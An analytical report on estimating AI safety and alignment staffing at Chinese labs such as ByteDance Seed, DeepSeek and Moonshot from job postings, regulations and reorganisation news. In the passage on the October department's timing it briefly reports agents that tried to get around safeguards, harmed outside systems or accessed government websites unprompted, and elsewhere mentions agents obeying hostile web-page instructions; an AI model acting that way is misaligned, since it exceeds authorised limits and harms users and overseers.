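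Regulators enforce the measures through a filing system. Under Article 17, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The law firm Han Kun (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, calls these the core regulatory requirements for such products. It also reports that a leading app-store operator removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps two weeks before the measures took effect, telling developers they lacked the necessary licences.

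According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a company filing a model runs its question bank and also gives regulators access before launch so that they can test the model themselves. Both the provincial and the national internet authorities must approve it. Companies registered 238 systems in 2024, bringing the total to 302. Each registration required people to write the questions, run the tests, fix the failures and deal with the officials.

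The content standards behind these tests are formally voluntary. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) was a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Jia Kai, in a policy briefing for a Tsinghua University research centre, notes that it was not binding and that its effect would depend on how regulators and companies used it. But companies could hardly ignore it, because the filing tests drew on its list of risks. The national standard that followed took effect on 1 November 2025, and more than half of it is a guide to assessment methods. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers are competing so hard and updating their models so fast.

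Several of the rules call for staff directly:

- The algorithm-recommendation rules of 2022, which also set up the filing system, require a provider to have specialist staff in proportion to the scale of its service. The regulator had first put them out for comment as the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), in DigiChina's translation.
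- The 2023 measures require companies to train and supervise the people who label their data.
- TC260's document calls for a designated person to take charge of intellectual property in training data and output. It also calls for staff to monitor the service, in numbers that match its scale.
- SAMR's annotation standard has a chapter on labelling staff, with clauses on their training, the allocation of tasks and their management.

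None of these clauses requires a company to employ anyone to study deception or dangerous capabilities. Article 2 of the measures also exempts companies that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public, so the measures don't require a company to examine a model it uses only internally. Legal compliance is therefore a weak explanation when a posting is for research on models that may never reach the public.

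The geographical limit also matters for the ByteDance jobs, because every posting that gives a location is for a job outside mainland China. The topics listed for the Singapore analysts (hate speech, self-harm and child safety) look more like a global platform's policy than Article 4. The jobs that Chinese law creates should appear mainly in Chinese-language postings for Beijing and other mainland cities, so the ten English postings probably understate how much of ByteDance's safety hiring is for content compliance.

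Chinese standards may come to cover more of the dangers that frontier-risk testers study. Concordia AI points out that TC260's 2024 document already mentioned long-term risks such as deceptive and self-replicating models. In January 2025 the committee listed possible future standards, including some on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks. The classification scheme would count anyone who tests for these dangers as frontier-risk staff, even if the company hired them only to comply with the standards.

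### Alignment work with no safety word

Keyword searches also miss people who work on alignment. ByteDance's *Student Researcher [Seed LLM Post Training]* job, for a doctoral student starting in 2026, involves work on reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. The student would make these scores reflect "nuanced human preferences" and improve "controllability". This work fits the definition of alignment, but neither the job's title nor its duties contain the word "safety".

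The job may not belong in a safety count. ByteDance connects controllability with following complicated requests, and wants to use the reward signals to expand what the model can do. Developers can use a reward model in much the same way to teach a chatbot to refuse to help a poisoner or to format a spreadsheet correctly. The posting gives no sign of how much of the student's time, if any, would go to preventing harm.

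ByteDance's *Research Scientist in Large Language Model (LLM)* raises the same difficulty. Its team studies interpretability among other things, but the duties list "preference alignment" between instruction tuning and model optimisation, and the next item is improving reasoning, coding and mathematics. The evaluation job at Seed mentioned above also includes interpretability, to improve tests and predict the limits of a model's performance. A researcher in either post could produce work that safety researchers use, even if the company didn't intend to fund safety research.

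Experts draw the line in different places. Concordia AI's count of Chinese safety papers includes work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses reward models. By that standard, the reward-modelling student would be a safety researcher. Applying it to job postings, though, would make nearly every post-training team a safety team, and the count would rise whenever a company tried to make its chatbot more helpful. It seems better to count only postings that mention a harm to study or prevent, and to list the others separately as possible alignment work.

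The same rule has to apply to American companies. In OpenAI's posting *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, the team's purpose includes making sure models are "safe, efficient, and reliable". An analyst who counted that job for OpenAI but left out ByteDance's reward-modelling job would create part of the gap between the two companies' counts. OpenAI's mention of safety as an aim is some reason to treat the jobs differently, but a weak one, because it is only one adjective in a team description.

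Finding alignment jobs requires searching for methods as well as safety terms. Useful terms include "reward model" (奖励模型), "post-training" (后训练), "interpretability" (可解释性) and "controllability" (可控性). Most results will be capability jobs, so someone has to read each posting.

### Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot

Five web searches found no safety postings at Zhipu or Moonshot. This is weak evidence that the companies have none, because web searches pick up English-language job boards much better than Chinese careers sites. The searches did not cover Alibaba, so the lack of an Alibaba example here is not evidence about its hiring.

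The postings that Wu and colleagues describe from these companies are all easy to classify, and none is a safety job. Alibaba's Qwen team wanted someone to develop a voice assistant for cars, Moonshot wanted someone to procure cloud computing, and Zhipu wanted someone to win business from large US companies. The absence of safety jobs among these examples is weak evidence about safety staffing, because Wu and colleagues did not compare the companies on safety.

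One search result was a *Head of AI Safety* job at Moonshot, a violence-prevention organisation unrelated to the company of the same name that makes Kimi. The job is senior and includes responsibility for a whole team. The organisation advises AI companies on extremism, child exploitation and mental-health crises, and it describes the post as neither engineering nor data science. The job would count as content compliance even if the maker of Kimi had advertised it.

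## Reading a reorganisation: ByteDance's two new departments

In August and October 2026, reporters described two new ByteDance departments whose employees an outsider might count as safety staff. One has around 1,000 people and mainly supplies training data. The other is inside Seed, and its remit covers alignment and frontier risk, but ByteDance has not disclosed how many people work there or whether they can hold back a model.

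News of a reorganisation is useful because it usually includes a named head and a reporting line, which job advertisements rarely do. It also makes it easy to overcount safety staff, since a company can announce a new department without hiring anyone.

### Questions to ask of a new unit

- Who leads it? The leader's last job is a clue to the kind of work the company has in mind. A former head of content moderation and a former model trainer would probably hire different people.
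- To whom does the leader report? It helps to count the steps to somebody who can delay a release, and to check whether that person is also responsible for getting the model out.
- Who moved in, and who is new? Moving a safety team changes the organisation chart but not the number of safety staff. That number rises only when the company hires people or transfers them from other work.
- What may the unit decide? It might only give advice, or it might be able to demand more tests or stop a release.
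- What resources does it have? Research on safer training needs far more than tests of finished products do.

Internal announcements seldom cover powers or budgets, which outsiders may have to infer from later events, such as a delayed release.

### The August department: "AI data and security"

Cheng reports in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* that ByteDance set up a top-level unit for AI data and security. It ranks alongside Seed, the AI product division Flow, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The article is an English version of a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr, which relied on several unnamed sources and had not heard back from ByteDance when it published.

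Adam Wang (Wang Yinglei), who previously ran platform responsibility and live streaming at TikTok, leads the unit. The platform-responsibility job may have involved content rules, but live streaming was one of TikTok's biggest sources of revenue, so ByteDance seems to have wanted someone to run a large operation more than to direct safety research. Cheng does not say who Wang reports to, but it is probably ByteDance's top management, since the unit has the same rank as Seed.

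Many of the staff already worked for ByteDance. The unit grew partly out of a data team that Fu Yue, a member of TikTok's founding team, set up in 2023 with about 100 people. The team first supported TikTok and Dola, the overseas version of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, and later took over buying data and checking its quality for Seed's models. It included product managers, engineers, buyers, quality checkers, and security and compliance staff. In June 2026 ByteDance began merging it with data teams from other parts of the company, and the combined organisation has around 1,000 people. Cheng does not separate the people who came through mergers from new hires, so the rise from 100 to 1,000 is poor evidence of a hiring boom, especially in safety.

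The unit's main job is to supply data for all of ByteDance's foundation models. Its staff set standards, find and buy data, generate synthetic data, and clean the data and check its quality. ByteDance needs a lot of this work because its leaders have ruled out distillation (training a model on another model's output). More than 1,000 people at ByteDance helped evaluate data for the video model Seedance alone, and more than ten data staff often supported each algorithm engineer on it. Most of these evaluators were presumably judging the material's quality rather than its safety.

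Both English versions of the department's name are misleading. "Security" suggests guarding data against theft. TechNode translates the name as "data and safety", which could lead readers to think ByteDance had created a safety department of 1,000 people. "Security" and "safety" are presumably both translations of the Chinese word *anquan*.

ByteDance used the name "AI Data & Safety" in its September posting for a model safety analyst in Singapore, which helps clarify what "safety" covers. According to the posting, the team tests and red-teams Seed's language, vision, audio and multimodal models, trains them to behave more safely, and researches safety policy. The department therefore does some safety work, although the analyst's own job looks more like content compliance than frontier-risk testing.

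The group doing that work probably predates the new department. ByteDance had earlier advertised the same analyst job under "Seed Global Data", with almost the same list of duties. The safety evaluators seem to have moved into the new department along with the data team. Anyone who compared only team names would have recorded a new safety group in September.

A reader who took the name literally could count 1,000 safety staff at ByteDance or none, depending on the translation. The real number is probably a small fraction of the 1,000, but ByteDance has not published it.

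There is no sign that these evaluators can stop a release. Working in Wang's unit, which is Seed's equal and not part of it, might make them more independent. But the unit exists largely to serve Seed, and Cheng reports that ByteDance requires a return-on-investment calculation for each data project, which would be hard to produce for a red-teaming exercise that finds nothing wrong. The only budget Cheng mentions is at least $10 million for data to train coding models and world models (which simulate physical surroundings), with no stated connection to safety.

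### The October department: "Model-Alignment & Preparedness"

On 13 October 2026 The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, reported on an internal email announcing a department called "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness". DoNews's *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (2026) reproduces the report at some length. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. None of the October coverage describes Yan's earlier work, so outsiders can infer little from the appointment.

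The reporting line is more informative. Wu joined from Google DeepMind in early 2025, reporting directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025). 邓咏仪 and 张雨忻 (2026) also write in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* that Seed's head reports to top management. Yan is therefore probably two steps below the chief executive, which is close for a company of ByteDance's size.

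But the first of those steps is Wu, who is also responsible for making Seed's models more capable. The pressure to do so is strong. Zhu Wenjia, another of Seed's leaders, admitted in December that ByteDance was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and that catching up would mean pushing the company close to its limits. To delay a model, Yan would first have to persuade Wu, who would have a lot to lose from the delay.

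According to The Paper, most Chinese model developers had put safety and alignment work under company-wide safety and compliance. Staff there don't answer to the people who build the models, but they are less likely to be able to change how a model learns. ByteDance's decision to put the department inside Seed seems better for research but worse for independence.

ByteDance first staffed the department by transferring the existing Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team, according to the email. "Chat" probably means the group that does post-training for consumer chatbots, one of four new departments that TechNode lists in Seed's August restructuring. If so, the transfers from Chat may have added to ByteDance's safety staff, because people who had been improving a chatbot would now be working on alignment. Moving the Responsible AI team would not have increased the total.

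In the August restructuring, Seed created four departments at once, for pre-training data, reinforcement learning and two kinds of post-training. Alignment used to be a team and is now a department alongside these. That is a real change, but departments are not rare at Seed.

TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) lists the department's responsibilities as specifications for how models should behave, safety evaluations, alignment training, protective systems and risk monitoring. The department is also meant to keep agents within the limits users have authorised and to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* reports that the email also includes a commitment to work publicly with outside researchers and independent evaluators.

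Legal compliance explains part of the reorganisation. Chinese regulators issued guidance on AI agents in May, according to *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an analysis by 郑嘉意 (2026) for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The guidance calls for limits on what agents may do, attack detection, permission management and third-party testing, all of which overlap with the department's work. 郑嘉意 doubts that regulation alone explains the reorganisation, and the requirements listed in the article do not include weapons risks.

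ByteDance also has a commercial reason. In June, Seed released a model that can use tools and carry out long tasks, and business customers will want to know that it won't misuse their files. Doubao had 382 million active users in June. According to The Paper, Seed believes safety and alignment will determine whether models can be used on a large scale. The department has a better chance of lasting because its work helps sell agents. But this commercial motive may also mean that agent reliability gets more attention than weapons risks, which few customers ask about.

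Recent incidents may have affected the timing. IT之家's *国内首家，字节Seed设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) reports the news alongside OpenAI's disclosure on 30 September that its agents might have tried to get around safeguards and harmed systems at more than 100 organisations. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had tried, without instructions, to access American government websites. ByteDance may have been planning the department before either disclosure.

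The biggest gap in ByteDance's disclosures concerns the department's powers. 郑嘉意 notes that the company has not said whether the department takes part in release reviews, or whether it can demand further tests or suspend a feature. The department's duties include evaluation, but a company can evaluate a model thoroughly and release it anyway. ByteDance has also not disclosed how many of the transferred staff came from each team or how they divide the work.

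ByteDance now has people testing the safety of Seed's models in both new departments. The October email doesn't mention moving the analysts out of AI Data & Safety, so they probably stayed there. No published source explains how the two groups divide the work. Counting only Seed's safety staff would leave out the analysts, but adding the whole data department would make the alignment researchers a small share of the total.

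### What the job advertisements had already shown

Well before October, outsiders could tell from job postings that Seed had a Responsible AI team working on the safety of models and agents. ByteDance advertised for the team in 2025 and was again looking for a research scientist in June 2026. A copy of an internship advertisement, Internexxus' *PhD Intern, Responsible AI*, places the team inside Seed and mentions openings in the United States, China and Singapore.

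The method partly succeeded here. The postings described the duties so vaguely that it was unclear whether the work was alignment at all. ByteDance built an alignment department around the team, which makes it more likely that it was, although the company could have given the staff new duties when it moved them.

The postings did not show the team's size or the plan to make it part of a department. A search for safety jobs would also have missed the Chat staff who moved, because their old jobs were in ordinary post-training. Staff profiles can fill a little of this gap. In 2025 a ByteDance Seed page described one member of its general language-model research team as working on "super alignment", the problem of controlling models more capable than people. The profile also listed work on reasoning.

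### Ten researchers and a promise of computing power

On 14 October Seed began recruiting ten researchers for the new department through a notice on its WeChat account. The jobs are in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose. A search for the original post found only press accounts. The fullest is 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026).

凤凰网科技 reports that the work has three parts. The first is basic work, which includes writing rules for how models should behave, building a scientific system of safety tests, and making models better at recognising and resisting risks. The second is research on safer training at every stage, from pre-training (learning from a large body of text) to reinforcement learning, with models automatically attacking and defending against one another. The third is preparing for dangers nobody has yet identified, including finding ways to detect them, block them and trace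 their causes.

The inclusion of pre-training is notable because safety research there means experimenting with the most expensive stage of building a model, whereas compliance staff can filter a chatbot's answers without touching its training. AsiaOne also reports that the department will develop environments for testing agents and tools to explain models' behaviour.

Ten safety posts are few compared with Seed's other recruitment. *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (心月, 2026) reports that Seed set out in April 2026 to hire about 100 new graduates. The comparison is a little unfair because Seed wants leading researchers for the safety posts, and one of them may matter more than several graduates. Still, it suggests that safety will remain a small part of Seed.

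Seed promised the new team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne. 凤凰网科技 reports only "resources and support" to match frontier research, without specifically mentioning computing power. Neither account includes an amount, a share or a time period.

"Comparable" resources could mean the same amount per person or the same total. If a model team has 200 people and 20,000 chips, ten safety researchers would get 1,000 chips under the first meaning and 20,000 under the second, and the difference would determine which experiments they could run. ByteDance could afford to be generous. According to 邓咏仪 and 张雨忻, Bloomberg reported in May that the company was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026. A thousandth of that would be $70 million.

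OpenAI's experience is a reason for caution. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team produced research, including a paper that December on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. But Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to giving it 20%.

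OpenAI's promise was much more specific than ByteDance's, with a percentage and a time limit. One of the company's founders was in charge of the team, but the promise still lasted less than a year. Seed has given outsiders no figure to check, so they could not tell if it broke its promise unless someone inside complained. Seed's promise is useful mainly as a sign that it expects applicants to care about computing power, as serious alignment researchers would.

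Seed's own record is more encouraging. In early 2025 it set up Seed Edge, a group for long-term research, and exempted it from the company's usual targets and performance reviews. By October 2025 a Seed Edge researcher had released Ouro, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly to get more computation out of them. So Seed can protect a research group long enough for it to produce something. But Seed Edge's work is meant to make models more capable, a goal it shares with the rest of Seed. A safety department may have to ask for chips to investigate a problem that delays a product, and there is no public record of how Seed handles such requests.

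By early December there was little news of results. ByteDance Seed was still advertising for ten researchers in a November copy of its careers page. It may have filled some or none of the posts, or it may not have updated the page. Searches for the department's name found no reports of hires or published work, though they were not designed to find individual papers or staff profiles. Two months is also a short time to recruit senior researchers.

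Tech商业 (2026), in *字节Seed大重组*, cites media reports that Huang Wenhao, Seed's head of model evaluation, had recently left. Safety testers depend on the same tools and skills as other model evaluators, though Huang's job was not specifically about safety. 彦飞 (2026), in *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑*, describes a run of other departures from Seed and ByteDance's other AI teams in the second half of the year. With this much turnover, an organisation chart can quickly become outdated, so its date is worth checking.

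### Was it the first in China?

Several outlets reported that Seed was the first frontier AI lab in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. Their shared wording suggests a common source, quite possibly a briefing from ByteDance, so the number of outlets adds nothing to the evidence. DoNews, drawing on The Paper, introduces the claim with "it is understood" and names no source. IT之家, citing Sina Tech, has the same sentence without those words. Yicai Global and AsiaOne both attribute the claim to The Paper. Other reports from the same day, including those of 财经网 and TechNode, leave it out.

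The Paper reasons that other Chinese developers had mostly handled this work within their compliance systems. That fits Alibaba, where the group's security team does part of it. But Alibaba had also reported doing alignment work. An earlier issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, covers the company's report on its alignment measures, red-teaming and content-screening tools.

Zhipu is harder to judge. It told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has at least ten technical staff. If the centre already existed in October with its own head and reporting line, and if product safety counts, it could be the earlier department. If it is a group inside another team, it doesn't contradict Seed's claim.

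CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, cast some further doubt on the claim. They run a Chinese AI safety community whose students include lab employees, and in November they wrote of "alignment & safety departments within each lab". But they also estimate that the main companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction, so they may be using "departments" loosely for small groups. They were also writing a month after Seed's announcement.

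The claim is plausible if "department" means a unit with its own head who reports to the head of the lab. Nobody appears to have checked it against the organisation charts of Seed's rivals, and an earlier chart from Zhipu or Alibaba showing such a department could disprove it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't mean that Seed was the first Chinese developer to employ people for this work, since Seed already had a Responsible AI team before it created the department.

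## When no safety jobs are advertised: DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek ran at least five rounds of hiring between March and December 2026, and none of the accounts below mentions a safety or alignment job. Moonshot's known advertisements don't include one either. The evidence that neither company employs safety researchers is weaker than five rounds would suggest, because some of the rounds could not have included a safety researcher and the accounts of the others name only some of the jobs.

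### DeepSeek's hiring record in 2026

DeepSeek used to advertise jobs only occasionally. In July 2025, Zhang (2025) found ten DeepSeek jobs on LinkedIn, the company's first there in months. A period with few or no postings is therefore normal for DeepSeek, and is weak evidence about whether it is hiring for any one kind of work.

In March 2026 it had 17 postings, centred on AI agents. Bloomberg Law named three of them: a researcher on agent algorithms, an engineer for agent infrastructure and an "Agent Data Evaluation Expert". ResumeGeni's copy of the careers page, made a few days earlier, lists the eight newest titles, which are those three plus a search researcher, an app developer, an operations engineer, a software tester and a buyer. Of these eight, only the evaluation expert could plausibly be a safety job. "Evaluation" (*pingce*, 评测) can mean testing a model for dangerous behaviour,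 but it more often means measuring how well the model does its tasks, and neither source gives the duties.

The June figures come from two sources that are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's snapshot of 23 June has 47 DeepSeek postings. Wu and colleagues found DeepSeek hiring in only two of the eight areas they compared, coding agents and role-play or companion chatbots. They don't say whether any of the 47 was a safety job. DeepSeek published its own recruitment notice two days after the snapshot, with 33 positions and the plan to at least double every department. (One analysis dates the plan to 15 June, but the news reports agree on the 25th.)

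DeepSeek sorted the 33 positions into seven groups: software development and algorithms, core AI systems, operations, products, data strategy, deep-learning research, and corporate functions. Xu (2026), in *DeepSeek on hiring spree*, lists the jobs that the company highlighted, including engineers for pre-training data and for supercomputing clusters, and product managers for data in medicine, law and foreign languages. 快科技's *DeepSeek全网招人* (2026) adds researchers on models that handle images and sound as well as text, and personnel, finance and legal staff. 罗亦丹 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布招聘信息*, picks out a "Frontier researcher" who would work on continual learning, self-evolution and new paradigms. None of these job titles refers to safety or alignment. However, the reports don't name all 33 positions, and for most of those they do name, they give only a title.

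By August DeepSeek was recruiting a data-centre team in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026), it wanted people trained in fields such as electrical engineering, heating and ventilation, and civil engineering. Liu's Chinese-language report *DeepSeek计划所有部门扩招一倍* (2026) had already described the same team's recruitment in June, so adding the two rounds together would count some jobs twice.

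In September DeepSeek opened about 150 engineering positions for people with two to ten years of experience. Tao (2026) reports in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* that none were AI research positions. Some of the engineers would work on the internal platform that researchers use, online services or data engineering. The others would build the computing systems that agents run on.

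The December advertisements are for two teams, one building agents for office work and the other building agents that operate ordinary computer software. TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (2026) describes the work as finding weaknesses in the agents' abilities, developing evaluation systems and producing training data. The evaluation concerns capabilities, such as designing a document well or completing a task on a real desktop.

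The December round is smaller than the August one but more informative. An agent that controls somebody's computer can delete files or obey hostile instructions hidden in a web page, so a company hiring people to evaluate such agents has an obvious reason to mention safety. ByteDance did so in its advertisement for the Alignment & Preparedness team, which would teach agents to check that they have permission. TechNode's summary of the DeepSeek jobs includes nothing similar, but it is only three short paragraphs long, and the full advertisements may list duties that it leaves out.

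### The probability of seeing no safety posting

Suppose none of the 47 postings in the June snapshot was for a safety job. Nobody has established this, but it is the assumption least favourable to DeepSeek, so it is useful to see how much would follow.

Let *s* be the fraction of a company's postings that are safety jobs over the long run. The chance that any one posting is not a safety job is 1 − *s*. If the postings are independent of one another, the chance that *n* of them include no safety job is (1 − *s*)^*n*. For DeepSeek's two known totals, this gives:

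| Long-run safety share (*s*) | Chance of none in 17 postings (March) | Chance of none in 47 postings (June) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 62% |
| 2% | 71% | 39% |
| 5% | 42% | 9% |
| 10% | 17% | 0.7% |

The March total is too small to infer much from. The June total would be good evidence against a large safety effort but poor evidence against a small one. If safety roles made up more than about 6% of a company's postings, the chance of seeing none among that many postings would be less than one in twenty.

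If DeepSeek does have a safety effort, it is realistically a small one. CMLKevin and Sun estimate five to ten safety staff per company, which would be roughly 2% to 3% of DeepSeek's workforce, a total Tao puts at more than 300 by the release of its V4 model in 2026. If the same share of DeepSeek's postings were for safety jobs, a snapshot of 47 postings would have a 20% to 45% chance of including none.

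The same arithmetic shows how far a snapshot with no safety jobs should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that DeepSeek wanted no safety staff and that 2% of its postings were for safety jobs. Such a snapshot is certain in the first case and has a 39% chance in the second, so the reader's confidence in the first should rise from 50% to about 72%. If the alternative were a 5% share, it should rise to about 92%. The snapshot can therefore nearly rule out a safety team that accounts for 5% of the company's hiring, but a team of half a dozen remains quite possible.

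These figures depend on the postings being independent, which they aren't. A manager who gets permission to expand a team usually writes several advertisements at once, so ten postings from one expanding team are closer to a single hiring decision than to ten. DeepSeek's Harness team, which builds its agent software, was so short of staff in June that its head, Cui Tianyi, described interviewing every day and placing small advertisements on various platforms. A company may also post the same job in two cities.

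If DeepSeek's 47 postings came from nine such decisions, each with a 5% chance of concerning safety, the chance of seeing no safety job would be 63% instead of 9%. Our hypothetical reader would then move only from 50% to 61%. The number nine is invented, but it is fairly clear that clustering makes a snapshot with no safety jobs more likely and therefore less informative.

DeepSeek said it was expanding every department in the June round, so if it had a safety department, even a small one, that department should have been hiring. The seven groups of jobs may not correspond to departments, and the unnamed positions could include a safety job. Even so, the lack of an advertised safety job seems to be the best evidence in the record that DeepSeek had no standalone safety department in June. It has little bearing on whether a few people did safety research inside another department, because DeepSeek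 could expand that department without mentioning them.

### Why the September round adds nothing

Although the 150 engineering positions look like the largest sample, it would be careless to add them to the 47 postings from June. The combined total would make the evidence look conclusive, because if 2% of jobs were in safety, the chance of seeing none in 197 would be only about 2%.

The calculation is wrong because DeepSeek advertised no research positions of any kind in September. That round would have included no safety research jobs whether the company had 50 alignment researchers or none. It also had no pre-training research jobs, which doesn't show that DeepSeek had stopped that research. The calculation has a second mistake, because the 150 positions belonged to just two job types and may have needed only two postings.

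The hiring round could provide a little evidence about safety engineering, such as building systems that detect misuse of a model through DeepSeek's paid service, because some of the new engineers will work on that service. But Liu reports that Cui attributed the hiring to data, training work and user requests growing faster than the existing systems could handle, with no mention of misuse.

A sensible rule is to count a round only if it could have included a safety job. This also excludes the August data-centre jobs. March, June and December remain, and only June included a broad range of research jobs.

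### A cybersecurity job that isn't a safety job

A keyword search of DeepSeek's June postings would probably have returned at least one apparent safety job. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a posting for a "Code Agent Data Engineer" whose specialisms include a "Cybersecurity Special Project". DeepSeek wanted people with "an attacker's perspective" who could find software flaws, write code to exploit them and design difficult tests for the model. It preferred applicants who had worked on finding vulnerabilities automatically.

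Much of this would fit a frontier-risk job, since somebody who tests whether a model could help with a cyberattack also needs to know how attacks work and to build realistic tasks. But a frontier-risk tester measures hacking ability so that the company can decide whether to restrict or delay the model, while DeepSeek's data engineer measures it to find out what the model can't yet do, and then helps train the agent to do it.

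The posting therefore describes a capability job. The duties don't include limiting what the model will do for a malicious user or deciding whether it is safe to release. The skill may well have defensive uses, because a model that finds flaws can help programmers fix them, but that wouldn't make the engineer safety staff in the sense used here. DeepSeek gave no further details of the project's purpose.

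The commercial background supports this reading. The Strategist cites a report by The Information that Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, shocked people inside DeepSeek in April and prompted the company's first round of outside funding. DeepSeek therefore has a clear reason to want the same ability in its own model.

MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, has a job called *AI Security Researcher*, which involves strengthening models' cybersecurity capabilities and using them in real systems. The Effective Altruism opportunities board, which lists jobs for people who want to work on major global problems, files it under "AI safety & policy". Anyone who counted safety jobs by the board's categories would have included this capability job in MiniMax's total.

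Postings like DeepSeek's are still worth recording in a separate column. They show that a company is building an ability that needs safeguards, which makes the lack of visible jobs building those safeguards more worrying. They also mean the company will soon employ people who could run frontier-risk tests if asked.

### Moonshot's advertisements

There is much less evidence about Moonshot, and none of the jobs described in it is a safety job. Wu and colleagues describe jobs in buying cloud computing, procuring data centres and coordinating the two. Most of the jobs in finding and selling to customers were in marketing. They also found openings for work on coding agents, speech, and image or video generation. In October the company advertised for a salesperson in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* (2026).

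Five Chinese-language web searches and one search of English-language news found no safety advertisement from Moonshot. The searches did not reach the company's careers pages, where such an advertisement would most likely appear. A table of safety postings should therefore list Moonshot as "unknown", not "0".

The DeepSeek calculation can't be repeated for Moonshot because Wu and colleagues don't give the company's total number of postings, *n*.

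Moonshot AI shares its name with an e-commerce start-up, which makes searching for its jobs harder. One job site advertises a *Staff Software Engineer* job in New York at the start-up, but lists Alibaba, Tencent and other investors in the Beijing company beside it. Checking the investors, normally a good way to identify a company, would therefore have led to the wrong one. Searching for the Chinese name, *Yuezhi Anmian* (月之暗面, "the dark side of the Moon"), avoids most of the confusion.

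### Four explanations for the silence

DeepSeek and Moonshot may have no safety staff, or they may do safety work within general research jobs, fill safety posts by referral, or prefer not to advertise them. More than one of these could be true. DeepSeek seems most likely to have few or no full-time safety researchers, with people in other jobs doing some safety work. There is direct evidence that someone at Moonshot does safety work, but not of how many people do it or whether it is their main job.

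The simplest explanation is that these companies have no safety staff, and DeepSeek's June recruitment drive fits this well. The company was recruiting for almost everything else, including administrators and a post open to people of exceptional ability from any background. Journalists and analysts also searched the notice for surprises. A safety research post would have been newsworthy, particularly for a security think tank, so the fact that none of them reported one is some evidence that the notice didn't include one.

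In its strongest form, though, the explanation has to be wrong. DeepSeek's chatbot had 129 million monthly users in June, according to Liu, and Chinese law requires the provider of such a service to test its output and file the service with the regulator. DeepSeek almost certainly has people doing this work, yet the accounts of its hiring mention neither content-compliance jobs nor alignment jobs. The legal staff it sought in June may do part of the work, and contractors may do more. Since the known advertisements failed to reveal this kind of safety work, they could also fail to reveal alignment work.

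**Safety inside general research jobs.** At a small company, the same person may train a model both to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek's advertisements for deep-learning researchers could cover both tasks. Its "Frontier researcher" might have to consider how to keep a model within limits as it continues to learn, but the title doesn't indicate this, and people can study continual learning without considering safety.

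Ordinary jobs may also involve applying content rules, even if the advertisement doesn't say so. DeepSeek wanted search engineers who could deal with different languages, regions and "content ecosystems". The Strategist infers that these engineers would adapt answers to each country's laws and political limits. The phrase is weak evidence for this, because it could simply refer to differences between, for example, Japanese and Brazilian websites.

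In October, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to weaken the model's hacking ability before publishing it for anyone to download, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Somebody had to decide which data to remove, take it out of both the text and the training exercises, and compare the result with a version that had kept it. These are tasks for people who train models. Moonshot did them without any known advertisement for safety jobs, so a lack of advertisements doesn't prove that a company does no safety work.

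Readers can also check this explanation against the duties listed for jobs on pre-training data, post-training and evaluation, which may contain terms such as "refusal" (拒答), "red team" (红队) or "harmful" (有害). If the duties never mention a harm, the explanation becomes less plausible.

A start-up may advertise no safety jobs because it hires by referral. It can find a few specialists through former colleagues and university supervisors, and alignment research in China is a small field where people probably know one another. This explanation fitted DeepSeek well in 2025, when it was smaller and rarely advertised. Liu's June report contrasts the company's new recruitment drive with its earlier, scattered hiring of core researchers.

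The referral explanation now fits DeepSeek less well, because the company has been advertising openly for researchers, engineers and office staff. It's hard to see why it would hire only safety staff through personal contacts. It might fill the first senior safety role that way, but advertisements for that person's junior staff should follow within a year or so. For Moonshot, the referral explanation remains plausible, mainly because so little is known about how it hires.

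A company might avoid advertising safety jobs because it worries that doing so would look like an admission that its models are dangerous, or like an attempt to set standards that the government considers its own responsibility. DeepSeek's reputation for keeping quiet gives this explanation some support.

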